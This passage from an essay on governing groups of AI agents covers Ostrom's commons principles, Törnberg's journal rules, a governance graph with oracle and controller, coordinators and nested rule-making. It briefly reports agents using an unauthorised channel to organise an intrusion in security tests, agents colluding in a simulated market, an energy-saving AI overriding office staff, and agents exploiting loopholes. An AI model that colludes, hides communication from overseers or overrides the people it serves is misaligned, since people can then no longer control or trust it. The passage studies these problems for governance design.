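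It is unclear whether agents should have a say in the rules. Pitt and colleagues treat current AI systems as tools and give priority to human values as long as they remain tools. They point out that terminating a participant for breaking a rule would not affect a program as it would a person. They leave open what part AI could rightfully play in constitutional decisions. In the meantime, agents could draft proposals and simulate their effects, leaving the vote to people.

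### Which of Ostrom's principles survive copying

Farmers who share a canal may expect to be neighbours for decades, so a bad reputation harms them. Törnberg warns that many human institutions depend on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, but agents can change identity, and their operators can copy or replace them. The table below lists the eight principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, following the list in *From Firms to Computation* (2025), and describes how each would fare among agents that anyone can copy.

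| Principle | With agents that can be copied |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Requires a register of principals, since the number of agents means little |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Still applies, though conditions may change faster |
| Users can help change the rules | Works if votes belong to principals |
| Monitors answer to the users | Software can watch more, but copies of one model may miss the same violations |
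| Graduated sanctions | Fails if an offender can return as a newcomer |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Still applies if the judge is independent of both sides |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to govern themselves | Still applies, but agents may answer to several authorities |
| Nested layers of governance in larger systems | Still applies |

Voting shows the difficulty most clearly. If each of the forty clinics has one agent and each agent has one vote, a clinic that starts 40 more copies of its agent will hold 41 of the 80 votes, a majority. One vote per clinic prevents this, unless somebody registers clinics that exist only on paper. Most of the principles therefore apply to principals who are identifiable and expect to stay, even if their agents come and go.

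The benefits of communication carry over to software agents less reliably. The simulated clinic teams running on Opus 5 did better without messages, and agents in OpenAI's security tests used an unauthorised channel to organise an intrusion. Pierucci and colleagues also doubt that AI systems reliably have anything like the moral commitments that help human institutions work, and would rely on formal sanctions alone. That may be too pessimistic, since ten of the twelve purchasing agents described earlier followed a plainly stated rule every time without being told of any penalty.

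### Institutions that designers build and test

Designers of a new online market can draw on what people already know about institutions and start before bad habits form. This matters because the market's users do not have generations to find good rules by trial and error. Ruan (2026) makes this case in *Governance by Design* for OpenClaw, a system of independently run agents that find one another through open registries. Using a checklist of 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan estimates that OpenClaw's existing infrastructure covers at most 19% of them. The estimate depends on yes-or-no judgements about each function and on accepting Parsons's theory, but the argument for starting early does not depend on either.

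Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions of AI agents and applies them to science, where agents write and review papers:

1. *Reciprocal contributions.* Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others. They may respond with superficial reviews or by trading favours.
2. *Accountable authority.* Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal to someone independent. Judging editors on past performance may encourage conformity or entrench those already in charge.
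3. *Separate functions.* One process decides whether a paper is sound and another how much attention it deserves. The two still have to work together.
4. *Independent judgement.* Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their views before seeing anyone else's. This helps only as far as their errors really differ.
5. *Criticism and correction.* Publication is provisional, and the journal rewards replications and well-founded challenges. It may also attract frivolous or strategic ones.
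6. *Human direction.* People choose the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods. Narrow goals may lead agents to neglect unexpected discoveries.
7. *Learning.* Those in charge watch how participants respond to the rules and revise them.

Törnberg proposes testing whether principles drawn from human institutions work for agents. Human societies with different rules also differ in their people, wealth and history, which makes the effect of a rule hard to isolate. With agents, researchers can give every group the same models, tasks and resources, and vary only the rules. For example, half the groups could have to review papers in order to publish, while the other half review voluntarily. Researchers could then plant errors in the papers and count how many each half catches. The experiments that compared coding teams with and without a safety lead used this approach.

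Rules can also interact, so testing them one at a time may give misleading results. The seven principles can be present or absent in 128 (2⁷) combinations, and running 20 groups under each would take 2,560 groups. An experiment that large is feasible with software agents but not with human societies. However, the results apply only to the agents tested, and a new model may respond to the same rules differently.

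Törnberg acknowledges that such experiments also cannot determine whether the goals are legitimate. A journal may produce more discoveries while pursuing aims that nobody authorised, so Törnberg would measure what a group can achieve separately from whether it keeps to human purposes. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents. It puts five of the principles into practice and has a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions. MoltJournal shows that designers can program such rules, but it does not show that the rules improve science.

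The governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues is a more formal design. Each node is a status an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and each arrow is a permitted change from one status to another. A public document called the manifest lists the rules. A program called the oracle compares agents' observable actions with the manifest, and another program, the controller, applies the sanctions.

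The theory behind it is the deterrence condition. If the sanction is larger than the most anyone can gain from a violation, and the oracle catches every violation, complying is the better choice whatever the agent's private goals.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a graph is easier to check than the agents. Any pair of agents might behave badly together, and the number of pairs grows from 780 with 40 agents to 79,800 with 400. The graph has the same few states in both cases, so designers can verify it once and then only track which state each agent is in. But verifying it includes confirming that sanctions exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and more agents, or cleverer ones, may find larger gains. The graph stays fixed while it runs, so someone has to notice when it becomes outdated.

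A version of this design reduced collusion in the simulated Cournot market. Its inventors accept that it moves the alignment problem from the agents to the designer, who has to choose the states, triggers and penalties. A graph with only two states, active and suspended, is easy to understand but may punish an odd price as severely as a cartel. More states allow finer distinctions but make the graph harder to calibrate. The theory does not cover who should appoint the designer, and a marketplace owner who designs the graph can write rules that favour its own products.

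### One coordinator

A single coordinator avoids several of these problems. Copies cannot outvote it, it can change a rule for everyone at once, and people know whom to blame. Coordinators also outperformed separate agents in most of the simulated comparisons described earlier, though separate clinic agents with plain instructions did even better.

In those simulations the coordinator served all the users and its goal was given, but in real systems somebody has to choose the goal. Pitt and colleagues imagine an office where an AI system told to save energy turns off the lights and heating while the staff try to turn them back on. Making that system the sole coordinator would end the struggle without settling whether saving energy should come before keeping people warm. They also warn that such a system may in fact serve people outside the group it governs.

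Rule by one can be good if it serves the common interest, which was Aristotle's test of a government, but Pitt and colleagues doubt that people can easily establish or sustain genuine consent to it. A central coordinator also needs information that others may be unable or unwilling to give, such as the data that privacy rules keep separate in the vaccination scenario, and any mistake it makes affects everyone.

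A coordinator is therefore easiest to justify when the participants already share an owner, or when they appoint it for a limited task and can dismiss it. In the second case, the participants still govern themselves and delegate only operational decisions.

### Limits set by public authorities

Public authorities can protect people who have no say in making the rules. A law against price-fixing binds shops that sell kettles even if every one of them would prefer a cartel. Governments can also enforce rules on participants who never agreed to them, and voters can remove a government more easily than they can remove a platform's owner.

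However, their reach usually ends at a border. Ruan reports more than 135,000 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations in 82 countries, and argues that parts of existing public frameworks presuppose a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. Legislation is also slow. The EU, for example, has delayed its oversight requirements for high-risk AI. Ruan adds that agents under competitive pressure may treat institutions as obstacles to get around, which is a problem for every rule-maker.

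Authorities make mistakes too, and need limits. A case study in *Governing Governance* concerns an EU directive that made telecommunications companies store records of people's communications. National regulations put the directive into effect, and both had to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2014 the EU's highest court annulled the directive because it interfered too much with the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection.

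Ostrom's seventh principle suggests that authorities should set outer limits and otherwise let users govern themselves. For example, a health ministry could forbid clinics to rank patients by ability to pay, but let each clinic decide how many appointments to reserve.

### Several rule-makers in one vaccination

John's vaccination shows why no one party can make all the rules. In Kampik and colleagues' example, John lives in State A and his clinic is in State B. State A's policy determines whether a carer for a vulnerable relative may be vaccinated early. Evidence that John is a carer may be in a medical record in State B, whose rules determine who can read it. The vaccination centre in State A decides who may take doses out of the cold store, and John decides which optional details his agent may reveal.

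Professional duties also apply. Regulations may forbid a doctor to favour relatives, but if a thawed dose is about to spoil and only a relative is available, medical ethics may support giving it to them. If John moves from State A to State B between doses, State B has to find a second dose compatible with the one State A chose.

Neither state can settle all this alone. State A can admit John to its queue, but it needs State B to release the record. The clinics and the centre have even less authority. A body above both states could do more, but it would know little about what a particular cold store holds. The European Commission proposed a common vaccination certificate that all EU countries would recognise. Travellers needed one rule for proof of vaccination, and the proposal provided it without requiring countries to agree on whom to vaccinate first.

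Nested rule-making of this kind still leaves gaps between levels. Kampik and colleagues suggest that John's agent could argue for an exception, and that the agent in charge of eligibility could grant it, refuse it or change the rule. Giving one agent all these powers is risky, because a persuasive request on behalf of one patient could then alter the queue for thousands. It would be safer to let that agent grant exceptions within limits and leave policy changes to the state.

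### How easy rules should be to change

Rules that change slowly give adaptive agents time to exploit them. Suppose agents discover a loophole that makes ten urgent patients a day lose their appointments. If the clinics vote on rule changes once a month, 300 patients may lose appointments before the clinics close it.

Changing rules faster also has risks. Kampik and colleagues warn that agents could revise rules faster than a person in command can evaluate the revisions, and that rules could swing back and forth. A rule that sends patients to whichever clinic was less busy last week may fill that clinic, and the next revision would then send patients back to the other one. Clinics may also hire staff to meet one week's rule and not need them after the rule changes.

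Rules that are easy to change also make it easier for a few members to take control. Imagine that a simple majority of the 40 clinics can change any rule, including who is a member. Twenty-one clinics could vote to expel the other 19. Eleven of those 21 could then expel the other ten, and further votes could reduce the membership to six, four, three and then two. After six votes, each valid under the rules, two clinics would control the system. Members who foresaw this might refuse to cast the first vote, but only if they doubted that they would be among the last two. Pitt and colleagues list such unrestricted self-modification among the known problems of self-governing systems.

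Dividing rules into Ostrom's levels lets some change faster than others. Software could adjust the number of reserved appointments daily within a range of 10 to 30. The clinics could change that range at a monthly meeting where patients are represented. Expelling a member could require the consent of both health services. In an emergency, the clinics might give one official wider powers. These should lapse after a few weeks unless the members renew them, because people who hold such powers may be unwilling to give them up.

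This arrangement works less well when adaptation affects the deeper rules. Suppose 25 of the 40 clinics come to rely on one vendor's agent to analyse proposals and recommend how to vote. Each clinic still has one vote, but the vendor can now influence a majority of the votes with a single update. The rule that gave every clinic an equal say no longer does what its makers intended, and most of the clinics that would have to change it are taking advice from that agent. The health services could step in if they had kept the power to revise the voting rules, but they would first have to notice that the same agent was influencing 25 votes.
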